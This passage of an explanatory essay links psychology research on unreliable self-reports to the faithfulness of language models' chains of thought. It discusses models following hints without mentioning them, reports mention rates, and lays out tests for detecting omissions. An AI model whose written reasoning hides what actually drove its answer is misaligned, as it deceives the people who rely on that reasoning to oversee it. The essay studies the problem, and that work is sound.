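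Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the pair's position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by observing what did. In several studies, observers who had only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

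Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this conclusion was too sweeping and hard to test, because Nisbett and Wilson could dismiss any correct explanation as a lucky guess. They also pointed out that many of the experiments compared groups, and a participant who had been in only one group couldn't know how she would have behaved in the other. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of a report depends on what people have to report and when. Someone thinking aloud while doing a sum can reliably report what she is attending to, but she is more likely to make up a theory if she has to explain afterwards why she did something.

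Smith and Miller's point applies to language models too. A model that answers C after seeing the hint has no record of the run in which it answered B, so it cannot report that it would otherwise have chosen B. But it could at least mention the hint, which is in its prompt.

Chains of thought are only partly like thinking aloud, the kind of report that Ericsson and Simon's distinction favours. A model does write them before it answers, but training shapes the text largely by whether it leads to good answers, whereas a person thinking aloud puts into words what she is already thinking. There is therefore less reason to regard the text as a report than there is with Ada's muttered "carry one", but more reason, when the task is long enough, to regard it as part of the work.

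### Judging the argument and judging the reasoner

A reader can accept a valid argument from premises she knows to be true, even if the model got its conclusion from a note, just as she can accept a proof that Lean has verified. Arguments from evidence need more care, because a hint may have led the model to pick out only the facts that favour C. Every sentence may then be true and the facts may seem to support C, although the evidence as a whole supports B. The reader therefore has to check the stated facts and also look for relevant facts the model left out.

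If a model writes that it will copy the answer from a note, and then does so, that is good evidence that the note influenced it. If its reasoning doesn't mention a note, that is weaker evidence that it didn't use one. Suppose that 100 answers in 1,000 follow a hint, and that a model never claims to have followed a hint when it did not. If it mentions the hints it follows 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, 975 answers will come with no mention of a hint, and 75 of those will have followed one. Seeing no mention therefore lowers the chance that an answer followed a hint only from 10% to about 8%. If the model mentioned the hints it followed 90% of the time, close to the best rate in Young's experiment, the chance would fall to about 1%.

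These rates come from models that nobody had asked to hide anything. If a model can leave anything out of its written reasoning, the reader may learn almost nothing from an omission. To learn more, she has to test the model. She can ask the question again without the hint, change a line of the working to see whether the answer changes, or set new problems on which Ada's method and a memorised answer would give different results.
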